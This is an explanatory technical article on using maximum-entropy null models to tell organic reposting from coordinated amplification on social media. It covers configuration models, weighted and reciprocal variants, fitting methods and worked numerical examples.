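# Maximum-entropy null models for telling organic information flow from coordinated amplification on social media

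## What coordinated amplification is and why it needs a baseline

In coordinated amplification, several accounts act together to make a message or an account look more popular. They might repost the same posts, push one hashtag, or share one link until it trends. X (formerly Twitter) prohibits running multiple accounts for this purpose. Meta has reported taking down more than 200 networks since 2017, a figure that includes cyber espionage and mass reporting as well as covert influence operations.

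Platforms hold private data on their users, while outside researchers mostly see public traces (which account posted what, and when) and must infer coordination from them. But people who have never been in touch also repost the same things, because they follow the same news or support the same party. Any method that looks for accounts behaving alike will also pick up this organic activity.

Null models address that problem. A null model is a probability distribution over random networks that keep chosen features of the observed one, such as how active each account is and how popular each post is. If two accounts overlap far more than the null model predicts, the pair is worth investigating.

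### Automation, coordination and inauthenticity

The word "bots" often stands in for three separate properties, and each can occur without the other two.

Automation means that software does the posting. X's *Developer Agreement* permits a group of automated accounts that post about earthquakes in different regions, if the owner labels them properly and does not use them to amplify the same message. Such accounts don't deceive anyone or work together to amplify anything.

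Coordination means that people or accounts act together. In Germany, for example, influencers and ordinary users posted personal messages under the hashtag #allesindenArm (roughly, "get a jab") to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of hidden backing and treats it as a genuine grassroots campaign, run openly by people.

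Inauthenticity is deception about who is behind an account or why it acts. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a single fake account run to mislead. Such an account involves no coordination and, if its operator types every post by hand, no automation.

Political astroturfing combines two of the three. Schoch and colleagues define it as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently, with or without the help of software. Platform rules are narrower. In its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, Meta reserves the label "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away, leaving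 rows of empty seats. As Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) recount in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this under its rule, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook users. They did mislead the rally's organisers, so whether their campaign counts as deceptive depends on which targets a definition includes.

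Even activity that serves a repressive government need not involve bots or covert coordination. In *It is not all automated and false*, Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026) studied the Iranian protests of 2022 on Persian-language Twitter. Five coders examined 1,388 pro-regime accounts whose posts had drawn more than a thousand likes in a day. They judged that 84% of the accounts were probably not coordinated and that most belonged to real people. The sample leaves out accounts whose own posts drew few likes, where one would expect to find hired amplifiers, so the figure describes prominent pro-regime accounts and not the regime's whole apparatus.

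For most of the 2010s, detection research focused on automation, one account at a time. A typical bot detector learns from labelled examples and gives each account a score. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, object that such tools do not measure intent and miss what accounts do together. Consistent with this, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, compared bot scores across three of their case studies and found that in two of them most of the coordinated accounts scored as human. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between automation and coordination in British election data. Language models have since made bot scores harder to check. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes that there is no public, manually labelled dataset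 of confirmed bots driven by such models.

### How posts become a network

To study accounts together, researchers turn their posts into a network, and there are several ways to do it.

The most direct way to represent reposting as a network is to draw a link from each account to every account whose posts it reposts. This network is directed, since Ana may repost Ben without Ben reposting Ana. It is also weighted if each link carries the number of reposts, so that five reposts give a weight of five. A node's degree is the number of its links, and its strength is the sum of their weights. In a directed network, both are calculated separately for incoming and outgoing links. Incoming strength measures how much amplification an account receives, and outgoing strength measures how much it supplies.

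Interaction counts alone do not distinguish support from hostility. In the month before the 2019 British election, Nizzoli and colleagues collected about 1.76 million reposts of the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn's posts and 414,000 replies to them. For Boris Johnson, the Conservative leader, they collected fewer reposts (285,000) than replies (382,000). A reply may be praise or abuse, and a network that treats every interaction as attention does not separate the two. The same study found a tight cluster of Conservative-leaning accounts that mostly attacked Labour instead of promoting their own side. A signed network can represent this because it marks each link as positive (support) or negative (hostility).

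Accounts that amplify the same material may never interact with one another. To detect them, analysts build a bipartite network, which has two kinds of node, and link each account to the items it used, such as posts, hashtags or web links. They then project the network by dropping the items and connecting any two accounts that had items in common. Mannocci and colleagues call the result a coordination network and point out that it can join seemingly unrelated users. Each type of shared action, or modality, gives its own network. Two accounts may repost many of the same posts but use very few of the same hashtags.

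### Thresholds and clusters

Around 2020 this projected network became the standard tool. Pacheco and colleagues generalized the procedure, and Mannocci and colleagues, in their survey, found much the same steps throughout the network-based literature: selecting accounts, linking them by similarity, discarding the weak links, and looking for groups in the remaining network.

The similarity measure usually gives rare items more weight. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives an account that used an item c times the value c × ln(1 + N/n) for that item, where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item. A single use of a hashtag is worth about 0.7 if every account used it and about 4.6 if only one in a hundred did. Each account's values form a vector with one entry per item. The cosine similarity of two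 accounts is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues examined the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns had targeted. They took 11,669 accounts, left out those with fewer than ten reposts, linked the rest by cosine similarity over the posts they had reposted, and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links. The remaining network included two prominent groups, one reposting messages in favour of the White Helmets and the other messages against them.

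The same team kept the top 1% of links in another case study, rather than the top 0.5%. Mannocci and colleagues report that analysts typically choose such thresholds arbitrarily. Some methods also require two accounts to act close together in time, and the permitted gap ranges across the literature from one second to more than a week. Another problem with a percentile threshold is that it always keeps some links, even if nobody in the data is coordinating.

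Clustering does not solve this problem. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) stress in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that the usual algorithms return groups for any network, including a random graph. Modularity, a popular measure of how cleanly a network divides into groups, can also be high for random graphs.

Nizzoli and colleagues avoided relying on a single similarity threshold. They kept statistically significant links, whatever their absolute weight, then raised the similarity threshold step by step to see which communities survived. Campaigners against the loan charge, a British tax measure, held together until only about the strongest tenth of links remained. The cluster attacking Labour had a characteristic level of coordination nearer the middle of the scale, so a cut-off suited to one group would misdescribe the other. Their approach measures how coordinated a community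 looks, which is an improvement on a yes-or-no label, but it was not designed to determine whether the community is authentic.

Accounts can be strongly linked without coordinating. Very active accounts are one example, since an account that reposts hundreds of items a week will overlap with every other such account. Popular items also create links. Pacheco and colleagues mention widely shared memes and the "share" buttons on news sites, which generate identical messages for strangers. Iannucci and colleagues add trending topics and daily rhythms that bring people online at the same hours.

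### What a null model adds

An example shows how a baseline deals with the first two causes. Suppose 100 posts are in circulation and two accounts each repost 10 of them, with 4 in common. Is 4 a lot?

If both accounts had picked their posts at random, they would share 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 post on average. The chance that they would share 4 or more is about 0.008. This is the p-value, the probability under the null model of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the observed value exceeds the expected value. The standard deviation measures how widely the random results spread. Here it is about 0.9, so z = (4 − 1) / 0.9, or roughly 3.3.

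Now take two busy accounts that each repost 50 of the 100 posts and have 28 in common, seven times as many as the quiet pair. If both chose posts at random, they would have 25 in common on average, and the chance of 28 or more would be about 0.16. The z-score is 1.2, so chance is enough to explain the overlap.

Popularity can also undo the first result. Suppose that 3 of the 100 posts were so viral that every account reposted them. The two quiet accounts then have those 3 in common automatically and need only one more to reach four. Each chose its other 7 reposts from the remaining 97 posts, and the chance that they overlap on at least one is about 0.42. An overlap of four posts is no longer unusual, because the null model now also holds the popularity of the viral posts fixed.

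Analysts call such a fixed feature a constraint. For account-item networks, the natural constraints are the activity of each account and the popularity of each item. One way to keep both is to list every use of an item as a row in a table, with one column for the account and one for the item, and then shuffle the item column many times. Maximum-entropy models achieve something similar by calculation, using the distribution over networks that meets the constraints and is otherwise as random as possible.

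Silva and colleagues applied an approximate version of the shuffle to data on an information operation from Cuba, a covert campaign that the platform attributed to an organiser. They compared two pairs of accounts with about equally similar hashtag use (cosine near 0.74). The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, meaning that random pairs as active as the second would nearly always be at least as similar. In their null model, the median similarity of two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at five hundred, so no fixed similarity threshold can be right for both ends of that range.

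A p-value of 0.01 means that the null model would produce an overlap at least that large 1% of the time, not that the accounts have a 1% chance of being independent. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, of which about 500,000 would fall below 0.01 by chance, so a test must correct for the number of comparisons. The z-score is misleading when counts are small. In the example, a z-score of 3.3 would correspond to a probability of about 0.0005 if the overlaps followed a bell curve, but the true probability is 0.008.

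A baseline can also be made of real people. Schoch and colleagues compared astroturfing accounts with ordinary users from the same countries and debates, linking accounts that posted or reposted the same message within a minute. This rule caught more than 80% of the accounts in the Russian Internet Research Agency's US campaign and wrongly flagged around 1% of the comparison users. The results also depend on who the comparison users are. Vargas and colleagues had used members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and a random sample. Their classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 on campaigns included in its training data. It fell to 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns and communities, mainly because of false alarms. Schoch and colleagues replied that politicians, whose staff often run their accounts, are a poor substitute for the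 citizens that astroturfers imitate.

A null model removes the need to find a matching population, but it can only account for the features built into it. For example, Silva and colleagues' shuffle does not constrain shared political interest, so two committed supporters of one party may overlap far more than their activity and the popularity of their posts predict.

### Where the field stands

Researchers have been slow to adopt such models. Pacheco and colleagues proposed them as future work in 2020 and suggested shuffling the bipartite network to get a p-value for each link. Two members of that team, Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini, co-authored the test that Silva and colleagues published in October 2026.

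Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 125 papers in a survey published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026. Several studies filtered their links by statistical significance, but many more used fixed thresholds, and most examined one modality at a time. Mannocci and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a statistically grounded definition of coordination, "including well-defined null models". Among the definitions they collect, Nizzoli and colleagues refer to "unexpected" similarity, Pacheco and colleagues to a "surprising lack of independence", and others to "anomalous" coincidence. Using any of these terms requires some account of what would have been expected, but few of the studies had specified one.

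## How a maximum-entropy null model is derived and fitted

In an unweighted repost network, a link from account i to account j means that i reposted j at least once. Counting how many times requires a weighted model. N accounts have N(N − 1) possible links, each present or absent, so three accounts can form 64 different networks and ten can form about 10^27. A maximum-entropy null model assigns each possible network a probability, chosen so that each account's expected number of links equals its observed number, with no other constraints.

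A null model that keeps the degree of every node is called a configuration model. *Reciprocity in Interbank Markets* (Honvehlmann, 2024) traces it to work by Bender and Canfield in 1978 and credits Park and Newman with deriving it from the maximum-entropy principle in 2004. *Analytical maximum-likelihood method to detect patterns in real networks* (Squartini and Garlaschelli, 2011) shows how to fit the model to a single observed network, which a test for coordination requires.

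### From entropy to a formula

Shannon entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If P(G) is the probability of network G, the entropy is

S = −Σ P(G) ln P(G),

where the sum runs over all possible networks. It is zero when one network has probability 1, and it is largest when all networks are equally likely (ln 64, or about 4.2, for three accounts). With no constraints, then, the maximum-entropy distribution is the uniform one, in which every link is present with probability one half. That would be a poor baseline for reposting, since most pairs of accounts never interact. The analyst therefore adds constraints. Here they require that each account's out-degree and in-degree, averaged over the distribution, equal the values in the data.

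The standard tool for maximising a quantity under constraints is the method of Lagrange multipliers. It attaches an unknown number θ_a to each constraint C_a, and a further one, θ_0, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. One then maximises

S − θ_0 [Σ P(G) − 1] − Σ_a θ_a [Σ P(G) C_a(G) − observed C_a].

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(G) to zero gives

−ln P(G) − 1 − θ_0 − Σ_a θ_a C_a(G) = 0,

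and solving for P(G) gives

P(G) = exp(−H(G)) / Z, with H(G) = Σ_a θ_a C_a(G).

Z is the sum of exp(−H) over all networks and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call distributions of this form exponential random graphs. The probability of a network G depends only on the constrained quantities, so if each account has the same degrees in two networks, those networks are equally probable, even if they differ in other ways.

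### The directed configuration model

Now let the constraints be the degrees. Write α_i for the multiplier of account i's out-degree, β_j for that of account j's in-degree, and a_ij for the link from i to j (1 if present, 0 if absent). A degree is a sum of links, so H is also a sum over links:

H = Σ (α_i + β_j) a_ij.

The exponential of a sum is a product, and the probability of the whole network therefore splits into one factor for each possible link. With x_i = exp(−α_i) and y_j = exp(−β_j), the two outcomes for a link, present and absent, have relative weights x_i y_j and 1. Its probability is

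p_ij = x_i y_j / (1 + x_i y_j).

In this model, called the directed configuration model, the odds that account i reposts account j are x_i times y_j, where x_i reflects how many accounts i reposts and y_j reflects how many accounts repost j. All links are independent, including those from i to j and from j to i.

Because the links are independent, a program can draw a random network by considering each ordered pair of accounts separately and adding a link from i to j with probability p_ij. Many averages can be calculated directly from these probabilities, without drawing any networks. For example, the expected number of pairs of accounts that repost each other is the sum of p_ij p_ji over all unordered pairs. Squartini and Garlaschelli point out that computing such an average takes about as long as measuring the same quantity once in the observed network.

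Maximising the entropy yields the form of p_ij but not the values of x and y. To find those, one maximises the likelihood, meaning the probability that the model gives to the observed network. Its logarithm is

Σ_i [k_i^out ln x_i + k_i^in ln y_i] − Σ ln(1 + x_i y_j),

where k_i^out and k_i^in are the observed degrees of account i and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs. The derivative with respect to ln x_i is k_i^out − Σ_j p_ij, the observed out-degree minus the expected one. At the maximum this derivative is zero, so the two are equal, and the same holds for in-degrees. Maximising the likelihood thus enforces exactly the constraints that went into the entropy calculation. Squartini and Garlaschelli stress that other network models can lack this property: the parameters that reproduce the observed averages may not be the ones that make the observed network most likely.

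*Fast and scalable likelihood maximization for Exponential Random Graph Models with local constraints* (Vallarano, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) proves that the log-likelihood is also concave, so an algorithm that climbs it cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The log-likelihood depends on the observed network only through its degrees, so two networks with the same degrees give the same fitted model, regardless of who reposted whom.

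### A network solved by hand

Suppose ten accounts each repost one of two targets: eight repost A and two repost B. The targets repost nobody and nobody reposts the ten, so the parameters for those links are zero, leaving only 20 possible links.

The ten accounts have the same out-degree, so they share one value of x. Only the products x_i y_j matter (doubling every x and halving every y leaves them unchanged), so we can set x = 1. The expected in-degree of A is then 10 × y_A / (1 + y_A). This must equal 8, so each account reposts A with probability 0.8 and y_A = 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each account reposts B with probability 0.2, so y_B = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each account's expected out-degree is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, as required.

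Other distributions also have the right average degrees. One gives the observed network probability 1 and has zero entropy. Another gives equal probability to each of the 45 networks in which eight accounts repost only A and two repost only B, and its entropy is ln 45, or about 3.8. The fitted model is more random, with an entropy of about 10.0, because its degrees can vary from one network to the next. For example, each account has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of reposting both targets, and the same probability of reposting neither.

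### A common shortcut and its failure

Many analyses skip the fitting and estimate the probability of a link as k_i^out k_j^in / L, where L is the total number of links. *Unbiased sampling of network ensembles* (Squartini, Mastrandrea and Garlaschelli, 2014) describes the undirected version as a standard textbook expression. For the hand-solved network, this formula gives 1 × 8 / 10 = 0.8, which is correct because all ten accounts have the same out-degree.

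In general, the shortcut of multiplying the two degrees and dividing by the number of links is only an approximation, valid when x_i y_j is small enough that the denominator 1 + x_i y_j is close to 1. For example, if an account reposts 300 others and a target is reposted by 400 accounts in a network of 100,000 links, the shortcut gives 300 × 400 / 100,000 = 1.2, which cannot be a probability. The exact formula always gives a value below 1. Squartini and colleagues applied the shortcut to the two best-connected nodes in a map of the Internet and got 43.5.

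The problem persists in sparse networks, where only a tiny fraction of the possible links exist, because it depends on how unevenly the links are distributed. Vallarano and colleagues analysed a network of reposts from the Italian COVID-19 debate with 436,551 accounts and about 1.49 million links, fewer than one in 100,000 of those possible. In that network, the shortcut would give a value above 1 for an account that reposted 150 others paired with an account that 10,000 others reposted.

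The error also spreads to less prominent accounts. The shortcut's values for each account still add up to its observed degree, so if they are too high for the most popular targets, they must be too low for others. Links to those others then look more surprising than they should. Modularity normally uses this same shortcut as its baseline, and in 2014 Squartini and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how much this distorts the communities that clustering algorithms find.

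### Fitting hundreds of thousands of accounts

The equations for a real network have to be solved by computer. The model has two parameters per account, so the Italian network requires 873,102 equations, each involving many of the unknowns. De Clerck, Rocha and Van Utterbeeck (2022), in *Maximum entropy networks for large scale social network node analysis*, attribute the limited use of these models on social networks mainly to the amount of computation they require.

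The first way to reduce the number of equations is to group accounts that have the same out-degree and the same in-degree. These accounts have the same equations and can share parameters, as the ten accounts did above. Most accounts in a repost network have few links, so many have the same pair of degrees. The Italian network has only about 4,000 distinct combinations of out-degree and in-degree, which reduces the system to roughly 8,000 equations.

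One way to solve them is fixed-point iteration. Rearranging the condition for account i's out-degree gives

x_i = k_i^out / Σ_j [y_j / (1 + x_i y_j)],

and a matching equation gives each y_j. The unknown x_i appears on both sides, so the program starts from a guess, computes the right-hand side, takes the result as its next guess and repeats. A usual starting point is each degree divided by √L. In the hand-solved network this start gives probabilities of 0.44 for A and 0.17 for B. One round moves them to 0.70 and 0.28, and after three rounds they are 0.76 and 0.21, approaching the exact 0.8 and 0.2.

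Vallarano and colleagues released a Python package, NEMtropy, that offers fixed-point iteration, Newton's method and a quasi-Newton method. Newton's method uses the full matrix of second derivatives to choose each step, while the quasi-Newton method uses only the diagonal. On the Italian network, Newton's method took about 6 seconds and fixed-point iteration took 7.6 seconds, and both reproduced every degree to within 0.0001. The quasi-Newton method took 40 seconds and was less accurate. The team recommends fixed-point iteration for large networks because the matrix in Newton's method grows with the square of the number of parameters. On a Bitcoin transaction network with 338,334 nodes, fixed-point iteration took half a second and Newton's method took 16 seconds.

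Fixed-point iteration is not always the better choice. On small, dense networks of trade between 162 countries, it was still off by about 0.03 of a link after 10,000 rounds, while the other two methods were far closer. For any method, the largest gap between an observed and an expected degree shows whether the fit has worked.

De Clerck and colleagues used NEMtropy to fit bipartite versions of the model to Twitter's archive of information operations. Fitting finished within seconds even for the largest networks, which had about a million nodes. Computing the p-values for pairs of accounts was much slower and took almost three days in some cases.

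### Hard and soft constraints

The model derived above meets its constraints only on average. Such constraints are called soft, and the resulting distribution is called canonical. Hard constraints require every random network to have exactly the observed degrees. The resulting distribution is called microcanonical and gives all such networks equal probability. In the hand-solved case, these are the 45 networks in which eight accounts repost only A and two repost only B.

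The probability of a link under hard constraints has no simple formula, because each link affects which others are possible. Analysts usually generate the random networks by rewiring the observed one. The algorithm picks two links, say from Ana to Ben and from Carla to Dan, and swaps their ends, so that Ana now reposts Dan and Carla reposts Ben. This leaves everyone's degrees unchanged. If either new link already exists, the algorithm skips the swap.

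Squartini and colleagues list several drawbacks of rewiring. Each random network takes many swaps, and when they wrote, nobody knew how many were enough. If degrees are very uneven, the algorithm produces some networks more often than others. In directed networks, it may never produce some networks unless it also includes a move that reverses loops of three accounts. Corrections exist, but they require recalculating a property of the whole network at every step. Squartini and colleagues were promoting a soft alternative, and they concede that the size of the rewiring bias is hard to determine.

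Soft constraints avoid these difficulties, but they let degrees vary from one random network to the next. If all of an account's link probabilities are small, the standard deviation of its degree is about the square root of the degree. For a target with 400 reposters, that is 20, or 5%. The relative variation is much larger for an account that reposted only one other account. It has roughly a 37% chance of reposting nobody in a given random network and a 26% chance of reposting two or more. Accounts like this are common. The Italian network, for example, has only 3.4 links per account.

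In most physical systems, the difference between hard and soft constraints vanishes as the system grows. Squartini and colleagues find that it persists in networks because the typical account's degree stays small however many accounts there are. Choosing between hard and soft constraints can therefore change the results, by an amount that depends on the data and the test. In principle, discarding every random network with the wrong degrees turns a soft model into a hard one, but only about one in 500 networks would remain in the hand-solved case, and practically none would with thousands of accounts.

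Squartini and colleagues consider soft constraints more appropriate when the data contain errors or gaps, because the observed degrees are then uncertain. Social media data often have gaps. In August 2021, De Clerck and colleagues tried to download posts from outside Twitter's archive that accounts in the archive had reposted. They recovered 28% of them for a Chinese operation and 90% for one attributed to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Soft constraints only partly solve this problem because they let the degrees vary around the incomplete count, so an account that has lost most of its links still looks much less active than it was.

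### What "unbiased" means here

Papers on these models often call them unbiased, which is true in a technical sense. The coin flips draw each network with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it, which simple rewiring does not guarantee. More broadly, any other distribution with the same expected degrees has lower entropy, so it makes some networks more likely than others without any basis in the degrees. De Clerck and colleagues therefore use the term "the least-biased ensemble", where an ensemble is the set of random networks together with their probabilities.

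This is a good reason to prefer the model once the constraints are settled, but it isn't evidence that the constraints describe organic behaviour. In the directed configuration model, for instance, Ana is no more likely to repost Ben if Ben reposts her. Friends do repost each other, so ordinary friendship can produce far more mutual links than the model predicts.

Changing the constraints can reverse a finding. In *Maximum entropy approaches for the study of triadic motifs in the Mergers & Acquisitions network*, Adam, Garlaschi and colleagues (2019) studied investment links between countries. They counted cases in which one country had two-way links with two others that had no link to each other. The data contained more of these patterns than predicted by a model that kept only in-degrees and out-degrees, but fewer than predicted by a model that also fixed each country's number of two-way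 links. Honvehlmann likewise found, for lending between Italian banks, that ignoring two-way links can produce spurious findings about groups of three.

The same thing happens with data on friendship and hostility. In *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks*, Gallo, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2024) used relations between states and between players of an online game to test whether triangles of three mutual enemies are rarer than chance would predict. They broadly were not when the null model ignored differences between individual nodes, but they were when it kept each node's numbers of friendly and hostile links. Both were maximum-entropy models, and each was the least biased for its own constraints.

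For reposting, the analyst could use the model with two-way links, which has three constraints per account: the number of accounts it reposts without being reposted back, the number that repost it without being reposted back, and the number with which it exchanges reposts. Friends who repost each other would then cause fewer false alarms. But a ring of accounts that boost one another also consists of two-way links, so part of its activity would look normal too. Whether mutual reposting belongs in the baseline depends on how ordinary users of the platform behave, which can't be determined by maximizing entropy.

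Even the basic constraints can hide a campaign, because the analyst measures them in data that may already contain it. Suppose the eight accounts that reposted A in the hand-solved network were hired to do so. The fitted model would still give each of the ten accounts a 0.8 chance of reposting A, so it would predict the eight reposts that A received.

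## Testing who amplifies whom, and how often

A test of how often one account reposts another needs a null model with weighted links. The weight w_ij of the link from account i to account j is the number of times i reposted j.

The simplest such model keeps each account's out-strength (the reposts it made) and in-strength (the reposts it received). The entropy derivation runs as it did for degrees, except that each link can now take any whole number from zero upwards. With one parameter x_i for each out-strength, one parameter y_j for each in-strength, and q_ij = x_i y_j, a weight of w has relative probability q_ij^w. The series 1 + q + q² + … adds up to 1/(1 − q) as long as q is below 1, so

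P(w_ij = w) = (1 − q_ij) q_ij^w.

This is the geometric distribution, in which each further repost multiplies the probability by the same factor q. The expected weight is q/(1 − q), and the chance of at least n reposts is q^n. *Multiplexity and multireciprocity in directed multiplexes* (2014) gives the equations that determine the parameters. For each account i, the sum of x_i y_j / (1 − x_i y_j) over all j must equal its observed out-strength, and a matching sum must equal its in-strength.

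Suppose the fitted model predicts that Ana will repost Ben twice on average. Then q = 2/3, and the chance of ten or more reposts is (2/3)^10, or about 0.017.

### Reposts as separate events

That probability depends on how we choose to count. *Statistical mechanics of multi-edge networks* (Sagarra, Perez-Vicente and Díaz-Guilera, 2013) argues that weights that count separate events, such as trips, phone calls or emails, need a different model.

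To see why, suppose that Ana makes two reposts and chooses between Ben and Carla, who are equally popular. In the geometric model, the three possible outcomes (two reposts for Ben, one each, or two for Carla) each have probability 1/3. In the event model, each repost is a separate event that can go to either person, so there are four equally likely outcomes. Two of them are even splits, so an even split has probability 1/2. The gap between the models widens quickly with more reposts. If Ana makes ten, the chance that all of them go to Ben is 1/11 in the geometric model and 1/1,024 in the event model.

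Maximising entropy over events gives, in a large network, an expected weight of

s_i^out × s_j^in / T,

where T is the total number of reposts. This looks like the shortcut that fails for unweighted links, but here a value above 1 causes no trouble, since one account can repost another many times. The weights themselves roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events. Sagarra, Font-Clos and colleagues (2014), in *The configuration multi-edge model*, derive exactly independent Poisson counts for undirected networks with soft constraints.

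If the expected weight is μ, the Poisson variance is also μ, while the geometric variance is μ + μ². When two reposts are expected, the probability of ten or more is about 0.00005 under the Poisson model and 0.017 under the geometric model. An analyst using a cut-off of 0.01 would therefore flag Ana under the Poisson model but not under the geometric one.

Platforms record reposts one at a time, each with a date and a particular post, so the event model is closer to the data. But its Poisson baseline assumes that Ana's next repost does not depend on her earlier ones. Most people repost their favourite accounts repeatedly, so the baseline treats ordinary loyalty as an anomaly.

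The geometric model allows more variation in repost counts than the Poisson model. Counts follow a geometric distribution if each pair's count is Poisson but the underlying rates are exponentially distributed among pairs with the same expected weight. Some variation of this kind is normal in organic activity, since two equally active people can differ greatly in how much they like Ben. The geometric model is therefore the safer default for flagging pairs, and a finding that appears only under the Poisson model is weak evidence of coordination.

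However, the formula fixes the amount of variation regardless of how much real users vary, and it may allow too much for busy pairs. If the model predicts 50 reposts, the actual number must reach 152 before its p-value drops below 0.05, compared with 63 under the Poisson model. The geometric test would therefore miss an amplifier that reposted its client at twice the expected rate.

### Adding the number of partners

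More seriously, both models spread an account's activity over too many partners. Suppose there are 1,000 equally popular accounts to repost, and Ana reposts 20 of them 15 times each. A model given only her total of 300 reposts predicts an average of 0.3 for each account. In its geometric form, it predicts that she will repost about 231 different accounts, and that the chance of her reposting any given one at least 15 times is about 3 in 10 billion. All 20 of her links would look extraordinary, although she is only reposting a short list of favourites.

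The remedy is to constrain each account's degrees as well as its strengths. Honvehlmann sets out the directed version of this enhanced configuration model, which has four parameters per account. Write u_ij for the product of the two degree parameters that apply to a link and r_ij for the product of the two strength parameters. The probability that i reposts j at all is

p_ij = u_ij r_ij / (1 − r_ij + u_ij r_ij),

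and if it does, the chance of at least n reposts is r_ij^(n−1).

For Ana, the model now gives a 2% chance that she reposts any given account, and predicts an average of 15 reposts for each account she does repost. Given that she reposts Ben at all, the chance of 15 or more reposts is (14/15)^14, or about 0.38, so her repeated reposting of him no longer looks unusual.

The analyst can test Ana's reposts of Ben with or without assuming that she reposts him at all. With that assumption, the probability of at least 15 reposts is 0.38, which tests only whether she reposts him unusually often for someone on her list. Without it, the probability is 0.38 multiplied by the 2% chance of a link, or about 0.008. The choice matters most for a hired account that reposts only one client. The model already accounts for the account's degree of 1 and its full strength, so its one link can never look unusually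 heavy if the analyst assumes the link exists.

Separate events can also be combined with degree constraints. Sagarra, Perez-Vicente and Díaz-Guilera show that the weights then follow a zero-inflated Poisson distribution, in which a link may or may not exist and, if it does, its weight is a Poisson count of at least one. The choice between geometric and Poisson counts still matters. If Ana reposted one of her 20 favourites 30 times and her average per favourite stayed at 15, the chance of a weight of at least 30, given a link, would be about 0.14 with geometric counts and 0.0004 with Poisson counts.

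There is good evidence that strengths alone are not enough. Cirulli, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond node strengths*, compared three maximum-entropy models on 46 weighted networks from trade, technology, ecology, social life and language. One model kept only node strengths, another also kept the total number of links, and the third kept strengths and every node's degree. They scored each model on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The strength-only model never scored best. The model with the total number of links did in 32 networks, and the model with every degree did in the other 14. The team found no reliable way to tell beforehand which of these two a network would need.

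In the same study, the strength-only model generally labelled more links as anomalous because it did not reproduce the real networks' sparsity. The networks were bipartite and the models treated weights as continuous, so the results apply to repost counts only by analogy. The cause of the error is the same in both settings, though, and Ana's case shows how large the error can be.

Another approach separates the two questions completely. Parisi, Squartini and Garlaschelli (2018), in *A faster horse on a safer trail*, developed a conditional reconstruction method for financial networks, whose individual links are often confidential. It takes link probabilities from any unweighted model, such as the directed configuration model, and finds the maximum-entropy distribution of weights given those links. The mean weight of an existing link from i to j is 1/(b_i + c_j), with b and c chosen so that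 every account's expected strengths match the data.

A researcher with repost data already knows who reposted whom, so they can set the link probability to 1 for each observed pair and 0 for every other pair. The test then concerns only how accounts divide their reposts among the partners they have. When Parisi and colleagues supplied the true links for world trade in 1990 and an interbank market in 2010, the method exactly reproduced how strongly each node's partners trade, and reproduced weighted clustering much better than with estimated links.

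Their weights follow an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric, which is a poor approximation for small counts. If existing links average 1.5 reposts, an exponential distribution puts almost half of its probability below one repost, even though every existing link has at least one. A geometric distribution that starts at one is better for reposts.

The enhanced model has already changed how researchers in other fields interpret heavy links. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) applied it to co-authored papers between countries and looked for links with an average z-score above 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had such links with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had no such link with each other. The number of papers they co-authored had grown, but by less than their research output would predict.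 Busy accounts that often repost each other can fall short of the baseline in the same way. A z-score of 2 is also a looser standard for a geometric distribution with a large mean, where it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, than for a normal distribution, where the p-value is 0.023.

### Mutual reposting

None of these weighted models allows for mutual reposting. The reciprocal configuration model does so for unweighted networks. In Adam and colleagues' version, each pair of accounts i and j has four possible states: no link, a link from i to j only, a link from j to i only, or links both ways. Their relative probabilities are 1, x_i y_j, x_j y_i and z_i z_j, where z_i reflects how many accounts i exchanges reposts with.

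The extra parameter can greatly change the predicted chance that two accounts repost each other. If x_i y_j and x_j y_i are both 0.05, that chance is 0.2% in the ordinary directed model. In the reciprocal model, with z_i z_j also equal to 0.05, it is 4.3%.

Weights complicate the idea, since Ana might repost Ben seven times while he reposts her twice. Squartini, Picciolo and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocity of weighted networks*, count the smaller number as mutual. Two reposts in each direction are then mutual, and Ana's other five are one-way. In three social networks, one of them a college fraternity, they found that 78% to 85% of all weight was mutual. The strengths alone would give 40% to 46%.

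Equal weights in the two directions are not enough to show reciprocity. If every account receives about as many reposts as it makes, the expected weights are equal even when everyone reposts at random. Two accounts that repost each other 20 times each may therefore have no arrangement between them, and the analyst has to check whether 20 is more than the baseline predicts.

A weighted baseline can account for mutual reposting by constraining three strengths per account: mutual, one-way outgoing and one-way incoming. Honvehlmann objects that this model, too, produces networks that are far too dense, and adds the three corresponding degrees, giving six parameters per account. Like the unweighted version, this model counts some of the mutual boosting within rings of accounts as expected behavior.

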